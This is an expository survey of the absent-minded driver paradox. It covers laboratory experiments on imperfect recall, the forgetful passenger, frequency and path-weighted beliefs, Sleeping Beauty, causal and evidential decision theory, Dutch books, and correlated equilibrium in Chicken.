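Huck and Müller (2000), in *Absent-minded drivers in the lab*, argued that the standard methods of experimental economics cannot make subjects absentminded. They therefore tested the two-agent model from *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, in which nobody has to forget. As Deck and Sarangi (2006) describe the experiment in *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab*, two subjects formed a team and received the same payoff, and each had to decide without knowing which exit was theirs or whether their partner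 had already acted.

When subjects changed partners at random, their behaviour came close to the equilibrium in which both agents continue with the same probability. This is also the best plan for a single driver, who leaves with probability 1/3 under his original payoffs. When subjects kept the same partner, pairs settled on one leaving and the other continuing. Piccione and Rubinstein had raised this equilibrium as an objection to the two-agent model, since a single driver cannot copy it. The support for the best plan therefore comes only from the treatment in which partners could not settle into different roles.

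The experiment cannot show whether a single driver would keep to his plan. Theorists dispute whether such a driver may regard his choice at the next exit as under his control, but a subject in the experiment has no control over what another subject does. Huck and Müller also did not ask subjects for their plans, so they could not compare plans with choices. Deck and Sarangi add that a subject who leaves is gambling with a partner's money as well as their own. They cite evidence that people like to let others make decisions, a preference that would make a team member continue more often than a driver alone.

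### Too many maps to remember

Deck and Sarangi wanted one person to make both choices and forget the first. They did this by dividing subjects' attention, relying on the finding that people remember less when they have to attend to several things at once. Their subjects, 54 students at the University of Arkansas, used handheld devices in busy places such as the student union. In each of 30 rounds, a subject had five seconds to choose "exit" or "stay" on a map showing three payoffs and to match a letter for ten cents.

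Subjects saw each of 15 maps twice, never in consecutive rounds. Their first choice on a map counted for the first exit, and their second choice for the second exit. A map came back even if the subject had already left the highway, in which case the second choice had no effect. In the original story, by contrast, a driver who leaves never sees another exit.

Afterwards the subjects looked at 16 maps and said which ones they had seen before. On the 14 maps that were not from the first or last round, they got 7.5 right on average, where guessing would give 7. This small difference was significant in one statistical test but not in another. Subjects recognised 63% of the old maps and wrongly claimed to have seen 55% of the new ones.

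Deck and Sarangi consider this a cautious test because the subjects had seen each old map twice by then. But the test came after the choices it was meant to check. The map with the driver's payoffs returned after eight or nine rounds, or about 40 seconds, and some subjects may have recognised it then but forgotten it by the end.

The table shows how often subjects left at a map's first appearance. On each map, between 48 and 52 subjects made both choices. The last column gives Piccione and Rubinstein's time-consistent rule. The calculation in the previous section also works for other payoffs. Whenever the best plan uses a coin, the time-consistent driver continues two-thirds as often as that plan requires.

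| Payoffs at first exit, second exit and end | Subjects who left | Best plan: chance of leaving | Time-consistent rule: chance of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5, 2 | 65% | 33% | 56% |
| 2, 5, 3 | 77% | 25% | 50% |
| 2, 4, 1 | 65% | 67% | 78% |
| 3, 5, 1 | 69% | 75% | 83% |
| 1, 4, 3 | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| 2, 5, 4 | 64% | 0% | 0% |

The first map adds 1 to each of the driver's original payoffs. On this map and the next, subjects left far more often than the best plan recommends, and Deck and Sarangi conclude that many of them fell into the paradox. But subjects also left more often than the time-consistent rule recommends. On the last map nearly two-thirds left, although a driver has no reason to leave there under either rule. Deck and Sarangi find this puzzling and suggest that subjects may have falsely remembered seeing the map before and so believed they were at the second exit. They note,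 however, that such false memories should affect the other maps as well. Some of the leaving on the first two maps may therefore be unrelated to the conflict between plan and choice.

In the last phase, subjects planned their route on four of the maps, without a time limit. A single choice applied to both exits, so "exit" took them off at the first and "stay" took them to the end. On the map with the driver's payoffs, 54% planned to stay but had left at the first exit in earlier rounds, and only 24% had ended up where they planned to go. In 2006, Deck and Sarangi wrote that behaviour on this map clearly demonstrated the paradox. In the published version, *Inducing imperfect recall in the lab* (2009), they say that the behaviour is consistent with a large portion of the subjects falling into it.

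### The same urn for plans and choices

Levati, Uhl and Zultan (2013), in *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies*, object that Deck and Sarangi's subjects had different options in the two phases. On the road, they could leave at one appearance of a map and stay at the other, which they could not do when planning. With payoffs of 1, 5 and 2, the best plan without randomizing is to stay, for a payoff of 2, while the best plan with randomizing is to stay with probability 2/3, for an expected payoff of 2⅓. Even subjects who made the best use of their options in both phases would therefore have left more often on the road.

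In their own experiment, 144 students in Jena, Germany, made every choice by deciding how many of an urn's 100 balls to mark "exit" and how many to mark "continue". The computer then drew one ball. In the planning stage, each subject filled one urn per map and the computer made a new draw from it at each exit, so the subject was choosing a behaviour strategy. The 56 maps combined 14 sets of payoffs with four background colours. Subjects learned about the next stage only after they had finished planning.

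In the action stage, the same maps and 16 extra ones appeared twice each, for a total of 144 rounds. Subjects filled a new urn every round, with no time limit, and learned their earnings only at the end of the session. As in Deck and Sarangi's experiment, a map's first appearance counted for the first exit and its second for the second exit.

This arrangement gave the subjects a clue, because a map that came up late in the session was probably appearing for the second time. Subjects did continue less often as the session went on. After allowing for this, Levati and colleagues found that subjects put only two or three more "continue" balls in the urn at a map's first appearance than at its second, and they estimate real recall at about 2–3%.

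In another version, the computer assigned a subject's two urns to the two exits at random, so even a subject who remembered everything could not tell which exit an urn was for. In half of the groups in each version, subjects also guessed which exit they were at and bet on their guess. They chose the safest bet 85% of the time when only forgetting kept them from knowing the exit, and 81% of the time when the assignment was random. So they seem to have been no surer of their position when they had to rely on memory than when the assignment was random.

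One set of payoffs was 0, 40 and 10, ten times those in the driver's problem. Each row of the following table describes a separate group of 36 subjects. For comparison, the best plan is to continue with probability 67%, and the time-consistent rule is to do so with probability 44%.

| What hid the exit | Did subjects guess the exit? | Planned chance of continuing | Chance of continuing at the exit |
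|---|---|---|---|
| Many similar maps | Yes | 78% | 44% |
| Many similar maps | No | 77% | 53% |
| Random assignment | Yes | 74% | 69% |
| Random assignment | No | 80% | 76% |

Ten of the 14 sets of payoffs created the same kind of conflict the driver faces. For each of these ten, subjects in all four groups continued at the exit less often than they had planned. Of these 40 differences, 35 were significant at the 5% level. On average, subjects continued 69% as often as planned when many similar maps hid the exit. The drop was much smaller when the exit was random and memory could not help at all, with subjects continuing 85% as often as planned. For the driver's own payoffs, the difference was not significant in the last group of the table.

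Every subject planned first and acted later, so practice or fatigue might have caused the change. But it was not a general shift towards leaving, since on the two sets of payoffs where continuing is clearly best, subjects continued about 97% of the time when planning and 95% at the exits. Carelessness would push choices towards an even split, but with payoffs of 30, 50 and 10 the chance of continuing moved away from 50%, falling from around 40% to around 30%.

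### Why people left more often than they had planned

Aumann and colleagues argue that a driver who has made the best plan has no reason to change it at an exit. The subjects' plans were not the best ones, which complicates the comparison. With the driver's payoffs, they planned to continue 74–80% of the time, which is too often. A driver who expects to continue at the other exit with a probability above 2/3 should leave at this one, so the reasoning of Aumann and colleagues recommends leaving more often than planned.

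A clearer test comes from a map with payoffs of 20, 50 and 30, on which subjects planned to continue too seldom. The best plan is to continue with probability 75%, but the four groups planned on 61–64%. If a driver assumes he will continue at that rate at the other exit, he should continue for certain at this one. If he thinks he can change his rule for both exits, as in Piccione and Rubinstein's test of time consistency, he should instead lower his chance of continuing to about 44%. The subjects lowered theirs to 42% and 50% with many similar maps, and to 56% and 58% with random assignment. These are group averages, and individuals may have planned quite differently, but the direction of the change fits Piccione and Rubinstein's calculation better.

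Subjects may not have reasoned that way, however. Levati and colleagues also tested payoffs of 50 at the first exit, 10 at the second and 30 at the end. Here the driver should leave at the first exit and has no reason to change his mind later. Subjects gave continuing a chance of only 2% when planning, but 23% at the exits. A driver who knew he was at the second exit would want to continue, and Levati and colleagues suggest that people are swayed by what they would do if they knew where they were.

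The guesses support this. With random assignment, subjects could guess their exit no better than chance. Even so, with the driver's payoffs, those who guessed "first exit" continued 75% of the time, while those who guessed "second exit" continued only 59% of the time. Subjects who bet heavily on their guess departed further from their plans.

This habit alone could make subjects leave more often than they planned. On all ten maps with a conflict, the best payoff is at the second exit, so anyone who half believes they are already there will be drawn to leave, without needing to compare whole strategies or think about what they control. Levati and colleagues also concede that the random version has more than one interpretation, and that under some beliefs Piccione and Rubinstein's approach predicts no conflict in it. The experiment gives good evidence that people depart from their plans in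 a consistent direction, but much weaker evidence about why. Nobody asked the subjects whether they expected to make the same choice the next time the map appeared.

### A retirement version, and a study of beliefs

In *Temptation and Retirement Accounts*, Salaghe, Papadovasilaki and colleagues (2020) turned the drive into an investment decision for 27 people, mostly students. A safe asset paid 1, like the motel, and a risky one paid 0 or 4, like the two exits. Subjects first said which asset they should plan to choose. They then tried to count exit signs that flashed on a screen too fast to follow. A coin toss had set the number of signs at 16, which made the risky asset worth 0, or 17, which made it worth 4. Each subject then made one decision. Sixteen subjects planned to choose the safe asset and did so, eight planned to choose it but then chose the risky one, and three did something else.

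Subjects in this experiment were not absentminded in the sense that matters for the paradox, because each made a single choice on the road and had no earlier choice to forget. Chance alone decided which exit they were at, whereas the driver in the paradox reaches the second exit only by continuing at the first. The risky asset was also worth 2 on average from the beginning, twice as much as the safe one, so a subject who cared only about the average should have planned to take it. In pilot studies many people did plan to take it, until Salaghe and colleagues began asking what people "should" plan to choose instead of what they planned to choose. Subjects also did not receive a formula for the expected value of leaving until after they had planned. The eight who switched may have been responding to the formula or to the change in the question.

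These experiments reveal little about how likely people think they are to be at each exit. Colombo, Lai and Crupi (2018), in *Sleeping Beauty goes to the lab*, studied a related judgment. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, a woman is woken once or twice depending on a coin toss, forgets any earlier waking, and has to say how likely it is that the coin landed on the side that means one waking. Some philosophers answer 1/2 and others 1/3, depending on whether they think being awake now counts as evidence about the coin. Colombo and colleagues varied the information in the problem and found that people's judgments fitted neither answer. People tended to treat being awake now as relevant evidence but gave it much less weight than the argument for 1/3 requires.

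## The forgetful passenger: what to believe and what the game is worth part-way through

The driver at an exit has to judge where he is and decide what to do. *The Forgetful Passenger*, by Aumann, Hart and Perry, isolates the judgment by considering a passenger who has no say in the route. The car leaves the highway with probability 1/2 at each of two intersections. Like the driver, the passenger cannot tell the intersections apart or remember whether he has already passed one. How likely is the car to reach the end of the highway?

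Before the car sets off, the passenger gives probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 to its going all the way. The car reaches the first intersection on every trip and the second on half of them, so when he is at an intersection, he gives probability 2/3 to its being the first and 1/3 to its being the second. The car goes all the way with probability 1/4 from the first and 1/2 from the second, so his estimate is now 2/3 × 1/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. It has risen from 1/4 even though he knew from the start that he would come to an intersection, and nothing he sees there surprises him.

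### A ticket at every intersection

Suppose that before departure, and again at each intersection, somebody offers the passenger a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car reaches the end. Before departure the ticket is worth $25, so buying it loses $5 on average. At an intersection it seems to be worth $33.33, so buying it seems to gain $3.33 on average. He should therefore refuse the ticket at the start, even though he knows he will soon want to buy it at the same price.

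Buying at every intersection is in fact a good policy:

| Where the car ends up | Probability | Tickets bought | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First exit | 1/2 | 1 | −$30 |
| Second exit | 1/4 | 2 | −$60 |
| End of the highway | 1/4 | 2 | $140 |

The average profit is −$15 − $15 + $35 = $5 per trip. A ticket bought at the first intersection loses $5 on average, as would one bought before departure. A ticket bought at the second wins half the time and so gains $20 on average, and since the car gets that far on half of all trips, this adds $10 per trip. The passenger would like to buy only at the second intersection, but he has to treat both alike. Buying at both is still worthwhile because the $10 gain exceeds the $5 loss.

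Aumann, Hart and Perry stress that the passenger never changes a plan. If asked at the start whether he should buy at the intersections, he would say yes, and he does buy there. He turns down a different offer, a ticket at the start.

His shifting estimate still breaks what philosophers call the reflection principle, which says that if a person knows they will reasonably put the chance of something at 1/3 tomorrow, they should put it at 1/3 today. The principle works only if the person will recognise the later moment when it comes. The passenger is certain to reach the first intersection, but when he is there he does not know that it is the first. If he knew, he would still say 1/4.

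This effect can also occur without absentmindedness. Suppose chance picks one of three routes with equal probability. The first passes only a church, and the second only a mill. The third passes the church and then the mill, and by the time the passenger sees the mill he has forgotten the church. At the church he is equally likely to be on the first or the third route, and at the mill on the second or the third. The probability of the third route therefore rises from 1/3 to 1/2 at whichever landmark he sees first, and he is certain to see one. Aumann, Hart and Perry give an example with the same numbers.

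### Two ways to weigh the exits

The passenger's 2/3 is a frequency belief, of the kind that Piccione and Rubinstein mainly use for the driver. If P(h) is the probability that play reaches decision point h, the player at an information set gives h the probability

P(h) / (sum of P over all decision points in the set).

This resembles Bayes' rule, the usual formula for updating a probability on new evidence, except that the sum can exceed 1 because one play may pass through the set twice and count both times.

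Path-weighted beliefs avoid the double count. The player splits the prior probability of each complete play that passes through the set equally among that play's visits to the set, then divides each share by the probability of reaching the set. The two rules agree when no play visits a set twice, so path weighting would not keep the probability at 1/3 in the example of the church and the mill.

For the driver who continues with probability 2/3, the rules give these results:

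| Where the trip ends | Exit he is at now | Prior probability of the trip | Frequency belief | Path-weighted belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disastrous area | First | 1/3 | 3/15 | 3/9 |
| Home | First | 2/9 | 2/15 | 1/9 |
| Home | Second | 2/9 | 2/15 | 1/9 |
| Motel | First | 4/9 | 4/15 | 2/9 |
| Motel | Second | 4/9 | 4/15 | 2/9 |

Adding up the rows for the first exit gives 9/15 = 3/5 under frequency beliefs and 6/9 = 2/3 under path weighting. The passenger's corresponding figures are 2/3 and 3/4. If he used path weighting, his estimated probability of reaching the end would stay at 1/4.

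Piccione and Rubinstein find both rules reasonable and have no firm view about which is right.

### What the trip is worth at an exit

Grove and Halpern (1997), in *On the Expected Value of Games with Absentmindedness*, asked how much the driver should value the trip once he is on the road. According to Piccione and Rubinstein, Grove and Halpern worked with pairs of a complete trip and a position on it, which are the rows of the table above. In the bar, the best plan is worth 4/3. At an exit, a driver with frequency beliefs assigns probability 4/15 to getting home and 8/15 to reaching the motel, so he values the same plan at 4 × 4/15 + 1 × 8/15 = 8/5. In the bar he would consider 4/3 fair compensation for calling off the trip, but at the first exit he would refuse it.

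Under path weighting, the value at an exit is 4 × 2/9 + 1 × 4/9 = 4/3, the same as in the bar. Frequency beliefs give a higher value because they double the weight of trips that pass two exits, and the disastrous trip passes only one.

Grove and Halpern conclude that, under absentmindedness, the expected value of a game part-way through is not well defined without further assumptions. With some reasonable assumptions, no inconsistency arises. Other assumptions make Piccione and Rubinstein's calculations correct, but Grove and Halpern think these also remove the appearance of paradox.

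The lowest price the driver should accept to be bought out depends on the details of the offer. Suppose first that a buyer turns up only rarely, and is equally likely to be at either exit. Three in five of the exits the driver sees are first exits, where the trip is worth 4/3. The other two in five are second exits, where it is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2. The average is 8/5, so a driver who sells for less loses money in the long run.

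Suppose that a buyer at every exit offers 1.50 for the trip. A driver who values the trip at 8/5 refuses. But a driver who always accepted would get 1.50 at the first exit on every trip, which is better than 4/3. The driver who refuses gets 8/5 by assuming that he will also refuse at the next exit, and on that assumption he is right to refuse now. Refusing therefore passes the test of modified multiself consistency, even though always accepting would be better.

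### What path weighting costs

Path weighting keeps the value of the trip steady, but it gives odd beliefs about the coin. In the table, the path-weighted probability that the driver is at the first exit and the coin will come up "leave" is 1/3. The probability that he is at the first exit and the coin will come up "continue", summed over two rows, is also 1/3. So if he learns that he is at the first exit, path weighting gives a probability of 1/2 that the coin will come up "continue", even though he has not tossed it yet and knows that it comes up "continue" two times in three.

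A bookmaker could exploit this. In the bar, the driver would pay $4 for a ticket worth $6 if the car continues at the first exit. At that exit, the bookmaker tells him where he is and offers $3 for the ticket. The driver now considers this a fair price, and if he sells, he loses $1 however the coin lands.

He can avoid the trap by going back to the prior probabilities of complete trips whenever he learns something new. Every trip passes the first exit, so on learning that he is there, he would again give continuing a probability of 2/3. But then he is no longer updating in the ordinary way, because two possibilities he thought equally likely have become unequal even though what he learned is compatible with both.

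Piccione and Rubinstein describe another set of bets, which they call "a sort of 'money pump'". A fair coin decides whether the player reaches an information set once (heads) or twice (tails). Under path weighting, the player at that information set gives heads a probability of 1/2 and each of the two visits after tails a probability of 1/4. At each visit, somebody offers the player a bet that wins $1.10 on heads and loses $1 on tails. The bet seems worth 5 cents, so the player always accepts. After heads the player wins $1.10, but after tails the player accepts twice and loses $2. Heads and tails are equally likely, so the player loses 45 cents on average.

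Under frequency beliefs, each of the three visits has probability 1/3 and the bet seems to lose 30 cents, so the player refuses it.

The player of the money pump still comes out ahead half the time, but one more bet before play makes the loss certain. Suppose the player can first take a slightly favourable bet that loses $1.50 on heads and wins $1.60 on tails. Together, the bets lose 40 cents whether the coin lands heads or tails.

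### Halfers and thirders

The money-pump example has the same structure as the Sleeping Beauty problem from the previous section, with each visit corresponding to a waking. Philosophers who give heads a probability of 1/3 on waking are called thirders, and their answer matches frequency beliefs. Those who give it 1/2 are called halfers, and their answer matches path-weighted beliefs.

Philosophers have not settled this question. Ackermans (2024), in *Sleeping Beauty*, tries to "put an end to halfism" with an analogy in which Beauty has a lucid dream each day. Baratgin and Walliser recast the driver's problem in the same framework as Beauty's and conclude that it supports thirding. Other arguments use a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one and that together guarantee a loss. According to *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, Hitchcock's 2004 bets seem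 to favour thirders, but Halpern showed in 2006 that a bookmaker can also make a Dutch book against a thirder.

The results conflict partly because the decision to take a bet depends on both the player's probabilities and what they think accepting it involves. The player in the money pump considered each bet separately. If they had reasoned that accepting now means accepting at every visit, they would have expected to win $1.10 or lose $2 with equal chances, and refused even with path-weighted beliefs.

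### Four combinations

Two theories of rational choice differ on this point. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent considers only what his present act causes. The driver's choice at one exit does not cause his choice at the other, so he holds the other choice fixed. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent considers everything his act is evidence for. The driver reasons the same way at both exits, so his choice at one is evidence of his choice at the other.

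Schwarz (2015), in *Lost memories and useless coins*, showed that combining the two theories with the two belief rules gives four different solutions to the driver's problem. The third column below follows from the formulas in Schwarz's 2008 draft. The last column gives the most the passenger would pay for a ticket at an intersection under each of the four methods.

| Beliefs | Decision theory | Driver's chance of continuing | Passenger's highest price |
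|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency (thirding) | CDT | 2/3 | $33.33 |
| Frequency (thirding) | EDT | about 0.53 | $40 |
| Path-weighted (halfing) | CDT | no stable rule | $25 |
| Path-weighted (halfing) | EDT | 2/3 | $33.33 |

If the passenger buys a ticket at every intersection, he breaks even at a price of $33.33. Frequency beliefs with CDT and path weighting with EDT both correctly make that the most he will pay. With path weighting and CDT, he refuses tickets at $30 and misses an average profit of $5 per trip. With frequency beliefs and EDT, he would buy at $36 and lose an average of $4 per trip, because he counts trips with two intersections twice in his beliefs and then counts two tickets on each of them.

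The two ways of reaching the driver's answer of 2/3 also differ. With frequency beliefs and CDT, the driver is indifferent between keeping to 2/3 and changing. With path weighting and EDT, a rule of continuing with probability b is worth 4b − 3b² at an exit, as in the bar, so 2/3 is strictly better than any other probability, and deciding by a fair coin is still worth 5/4. Schwarz concluded in the draft that halfers face no paradox.

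Under frequency beliefs and EDT, the driver's beliefs change with the rule he is considering. A rule of continuing with probability b then seems to be worth (8b − 6b²)/(1 + b), which is highest at b = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53. Piccione and Rubinstein's time-consistent rule has a lower probability of continuing, 4/9, because their driver keeps the beliefs that fit his old rule while he compares new rules.

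The remaining combination, path weighting with CDT, gives no answer the driver could stick to. If he expects to continue at the other exit with a probability below about 0.74, he should continue for certain at this one. If he expects a higher probability, he should leave for certain. At 0.74 the two options are equally good, but both are better than tossing any coin, because path weighting changes the odds of a coin that he tosses at the first exit. So if he expects to use a coin, he would rather not use it, whatever its odds. Schwarz, in *Absentmindedness and persistent instability*, calls a decision problem unstable if deciding on one option makes another preferable, and points out that on one interpretation the driver's problem stays unstable even when he can randomise. In the 2008 draft, Schwarz suggested that the causal halfer should perhaps not hold fixed the rule that the driver uses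 "at any exit", because it includes the one he is using now.

### Which combinations fit the best plan

The two combinations that give the passenger the right price also work more generally. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, credit a series of papers, including work by Briggs in 2010 and by Oesterheld and Conitzer, with showing how each belief rule can lead to good decisions if one combines it with a suitable decision theory. Thirding goes with CDT and halfing with EDT. (Tewolde and colleagues call the two belief rules generalized thirding and generalized double halving.)

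A CDT equilibrium is a strategy that passes the single-visit test of modified multiself consistency. A strategy is an EDT equilibrium if, given path-weighted beliefs, the player cannot gain by changing the lottery at all visits to any single information set together. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that every ex ante optimal strategy is an EDT equilibrium and every EDT equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium.

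The first part follows from path weighting. At an information set, the value of a strategy is the sum of probability times payoff over all complete plays that pass through the set, divided by the probability of reaching the set. The player's choice at the set doesn't affect the probability of reaching it, so the divisor is the same for every lottery the player might use there. The choice also doesn't affect plays that miss the set. The player therefore ranks the lotteries as they would have before play, and if the plan was the best one, no change looks better.

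The second part follows from the calculation in the section on the driver. With frequency beliefs, the gain from a change at one visit is proportional to the gain from a very small change at every visit. If no change helps when made at every visit, then no small one does, so no change at a single visit helps either.

Neither statement holds in reverse. When the driver's payoffs are 1, 0 and 2, always leaving is a CDT equilibrium but not an EDT equilibrium, since he would do better to continue at both exits. In an example from Tewolde and colleagues, a player can earn 5 only by taking two different actions at two visits to the same set, and a third action earns nothing. A player who always takes the third action gains nothing by switching at one visit, or by switching to the same other action at both, but would gain by tossing a coin between the other two at each visit.

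An EDT equilibrium can be worse than the best plan when there are several information sets. In Ann's matching problem, she can still get stuck on the worse side, because her two moves belong to different sets and the equilibrium test changes her choice at only one set at a time.

According to Conitzer's *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, in games where the payouts from separate decisions add up, a thirder who follows CDT maximises the expected payout as judged before play, while a halfer sometimes fails to. The passenger's game is one of these, because what one ticket pays does not depend on whether he bought another.

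### Bets against the evidential driver

Combining frequency beliefs with EDT guarantees a loss in the coin example. Before play, the player accepts a favourable bet that wins $2.75 on heads and loses $2.25 on tails. At each visit, somebody then offers a bet that loses $3 on heads and wins $1 on tails. The player gives tails a probability of 2/3 and assumes that accepting now means accepting at both visits after tails, so the bet seems worth 2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 3 = 1/3 of a dollar, and the player accepts. The total is a loss of 25 cents whether the coin lands heads or tails.

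*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* defends this kind of combination. It lists objections that lead people to reject the combination, including the charge of double counting and Dutch books from Briggs and from Oesterheld and Conitzer.

EDT with path weighting avoids the bets described so far, but it may not be safe in general. In *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, Conitzer (2017) argues that followers of EDT accept a losing set of bets in a variant of the Sleeping Beauty problem, whether they are halfers or thirders. The argument requires an act to be evidence about what the agent does at other decision points where the information is different but symmetric. An EDT equilibrium ignores such evidence because it considers changes at only one information set at a time. The positive result and the Dutch book are therefore compatible, but someone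 who takes EDT seriously needs a reason to treat an act as evidence only about acts at the same information set.

### The case for 0.53

In 2024 Silvia Milano and Andrés Perea argued that the driver at an exit should continue with probability 0.53 after all. They reject the assumption that he learns nothing on reaching an exit. Their model has two periods and three possible trips, which end in the disastrous area, at home or at the motel. That makes six possibilities, with each trip's probability divided equally between its two periods. In the second period of the disastrous trip he has already left the highway, so when he sees an exit he can rule that possibility out.

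If he updates on this by Bayes' rule, the probability that he is at the first exit is 1/(1 + p), the same as under frequency beliefs. He then chooses the p that maximizes his expected payoff, letting his beliefs change with p, and gets p = 0.53. Milano and Perea note that he would get p = 2/3 if he moved all the probability of the excluded possibility to the first period of the disastrous trip. That amounts to path weighting.

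They choose between these methods with a betting argument. The driver takes one bet before the trip and another at every exit, and both depend on whether he ends up somewhere safe, meaning at home or the motel. On a safe trip he takes the second bet twice. Let P be his probability of ending up safe as judged before the trip, and Q his probability at an exit. Milano and Perea prove that no such pair of bets can guarantee him a loss if and only if

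Q/(1 − Q) = 2P/(1 − P).

Bayesian updating in their model satisfies this condition, and path weighting violates it because it keeps Q equal to P.

The theorem is a good argument that someone who considers each bet separately should hold frequency beliefs, but it does not favour 0.53 over 2/3. A driver who continues with probability 2/3 has P = 2/3 and, under frequency beliefs, Q = 4/5. Both sides of the equation then equal 4, so he is as safe from these bets as a driver who uses 0.53. The condition restricts his beliefs given his rule, and every continuation probability between 0 and 1 has beliefs that satisfy it.

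The argument also treats bets and driving differently. When the driver considers a bet at an exit, Milano and Perea have him count only that bet, because he has no immediate control over what he accepts at the other exit. When he considers how to drive, he chooses a single p for both exits. They defend this by saying that the driver reasons the same way at both exits, so his choices there would probably change together, but that is also true of his choices about bets.

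If he treated bets the way he treats driving, their recommendation of p = 0.53 would expose him to a Dutch book. His probability of ending up safe is 0.53 as judged in the bar and 0.69 as judged at an exit. In the bar he accepts a bet that loses $2.20 if he ends up safe and wins $2.80 otherwise. At each exit he can take a bet that wins $1 if he ends up safe and loses $3 otherwise. He refuses this second bet if he considers it singly. If he assumes that he will take it at both exits of a safe trip, it seems to be worth 0.69 × 2 − 0.31 × 3, or about 45 cents, so he accepts. He then loses 20 cents wherever he ends up. If he instead treats driving the way he treats bets, holding his behaviour at the other exit fixed, the stable rule is p = 2/3.

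Milano and Perea also propose removing the conflict by changing the story. The driver is unsure beforehand at which exits his attention will lapse, and if it lapses he drives past without noticing. Planning to leave gets him home only if he misses the first exit and notices the second. Planning to leave is better than planning to continue if four times the probability that he misses only the first exit, plus the probability that he misses both, is more than 1. Seeing an exit rules out missing both, but he would have reached the motel under either plan in that case, so his preference stays the same. However, this driver knows what he will do at any exit he notices, and his chance of getting home depends on his lapses rather than on a coin he can choose.

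In the original story, acting on 0.53 costs the driver money. Schwarz's draft mentions that one could charge him for switching coins. At an exit, the 0.53 coin seems to be worth 1.67 and the 2/3 coin only 1.60, so he would pay a small fee to switch to the 0.53 coin. But that coin earns about 1.28 per trip, compared with 1.33 for the 2/3 coin.

Milano and Perea accept that a driver who must fix his rule in the bar should choose 2/3. They compare him to a passenger, because he has no control once the car is moving. They think a driver who is free to choose at the exit should use 0.53, and they deny that this is inconsistent, since he has updated on new evidence. On their account, then, being free to choose on the road lowers the driver's average earnings.

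## A signal the players may not act on: correlated play and the doubled game

The driver and the passenger cannot use certain information because they have forgotten it. Players who forget nothing can face a similar limit. For instance, two people may let a machine choose their moves and give up the right to switch to another move after seeing its choice. This section starts with players who keep that right, to make clear what the others give up.

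### Advice in a game of Chicken

In Chicken, Ann and Bob each either yield or act boldly. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Bob yields | Bob is bold |
|---|---|---|
| Ann yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Ann is bold | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one player is bold and the other yields. In the third, each player yields with probability 2/3 and has an expected payoff of 14/3, or about 4.67.

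Suppose a mediator picks one of the three cells other than (0, 0), each with probability 1/3, and tells each player only their own part. Suppose also that Bob follows his advice. If Ann hears "be bold", she knows that Bob heard "yield", so she earns 7 by being bold and would earn 6 by yielding. If she hears "yield", Bob is equally likely to have heard either word, so yielding is worth (6 + 2)/2 = 4 and being bold is worth 7/2 = 3.5. Ann therefore does best to follow her advice in both cases, and the same holds for Bob if Ann follows hers. Before the advice comes, each expects (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5. Their expected total of 10 is higher than in any Nash equilibrium, so no lottery over those equilibria could match it.

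The mediator's plan is a correlated equilibrium, a concept that Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. It is a probability distribution p over combinations of actions from which no player gains by disobeying. For every action a that the mediator may recommend to a player, and every alternative b,

Σ p(a, s) × [u(a, s) − u(b, s)] ≥ 0,

where u is the player's payoff and the sum runs over the other players' actions s.

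The plan works only because each player does not see the whole draw. If Ann saw all of it, she would be bold whenever the mediator picked "both yield", since she would get 7 instead of 6.

The players do not need an actual mediator. *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987), the source of this example, shows that the distribution of the players' actions must be a correlated equilibrium under two assumptions, whatever private information they have. The players began with the same probabilities, and it is common knowledge that each maximises their expected payoff. (Something is common knowledge if everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on.) To see why, note that whenever Ann chooses to yield, yielding is her best action given what she knows. It is therefore also best on average over all the cases in which she yields. If she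 had only a recommendation to yield, she would know only that she was in one of these cases, so yielding would still be best.

### What a player expects after hearing the advice

Ann expects a payoff of 5 before she hears the advice. Afterward, she expects 7 if the advice is "be bold", which happens one time in three, and 4 otherwise. Her later expectations average out to the earlier one, since 1/3 × 7 + 2/3 × 4 = 5. In *Rational Expectations in Games*, Aumann and Dreze (2008) asked which expectations of this kind a player can reasonably hold.

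They describe each player by a set of possible types. A type specifies the player's action and the probabilities the player gives to the other players' types. The players have a common prior if all these probabilities come from a single distribution over combinations of types, which each player updates on learning their own type. Rationality is common knowledge if every type's action is best given its beliefs. A rational expectation is the payoff that a type of player expects when there is a common prior and rationality is common knowledge. Under the mediator's plan in Chicken, 7 and 4 are both rational expectations.

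Nobody forgets anything in Aumann and Dreze's model, but their paper provides a way to value a game from inside one player's information, which is also what Grove and Halpern wanted for the driver. Valuing the game is easier here because each player learns their type only once per play, so ordinary updating determines what they believe and there are no repeated visits to count.

### Two signals for the same action

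Aumann and Dreze's main theorem uses the doubled game, in which each of Ann's strategies appears twice with identical payoffs. Her rational expectations in the original game are exactly the payoffs she can expect after hearing a recommendation in some correlated equilibrium of the doubled game.

Listing a strategy twice lets the mediator recommend the same action in two ways that carry different information. Suppose the mediator makes the same draw as before and writes Ann's advice on a card. When the draw is "Ann yields, Bob is bold", the mediator tosses a fair coin and uses a blue card if it lands heads. In every other case the card is white.

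| What Ann receives | Probability | Chance that Bob yields | What she expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Be bold", white card | 1/3 | 1 | 7 |
| "Yield", white card | 1/2 | 2/3 | 14/3 |
| "Yield", blue card | 1/6 | 0 | 2 |

Ann still has no reason to disobey. With a white "yield" card, yielding and being bold are both worth 14/3 to her. With a blue one, yielding is worth 2 and being bold is worth nothing. Bob's advice is as informative as before, and the players end up in each cell just as often. But an equilibrium of the original game has only one "yield" signal for Ann, which is worth 4, the weighted average of 14/3 and 2. Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, credit Bach and Perea with the general point that two devices can produce the same play but leave the players with different beliefs.

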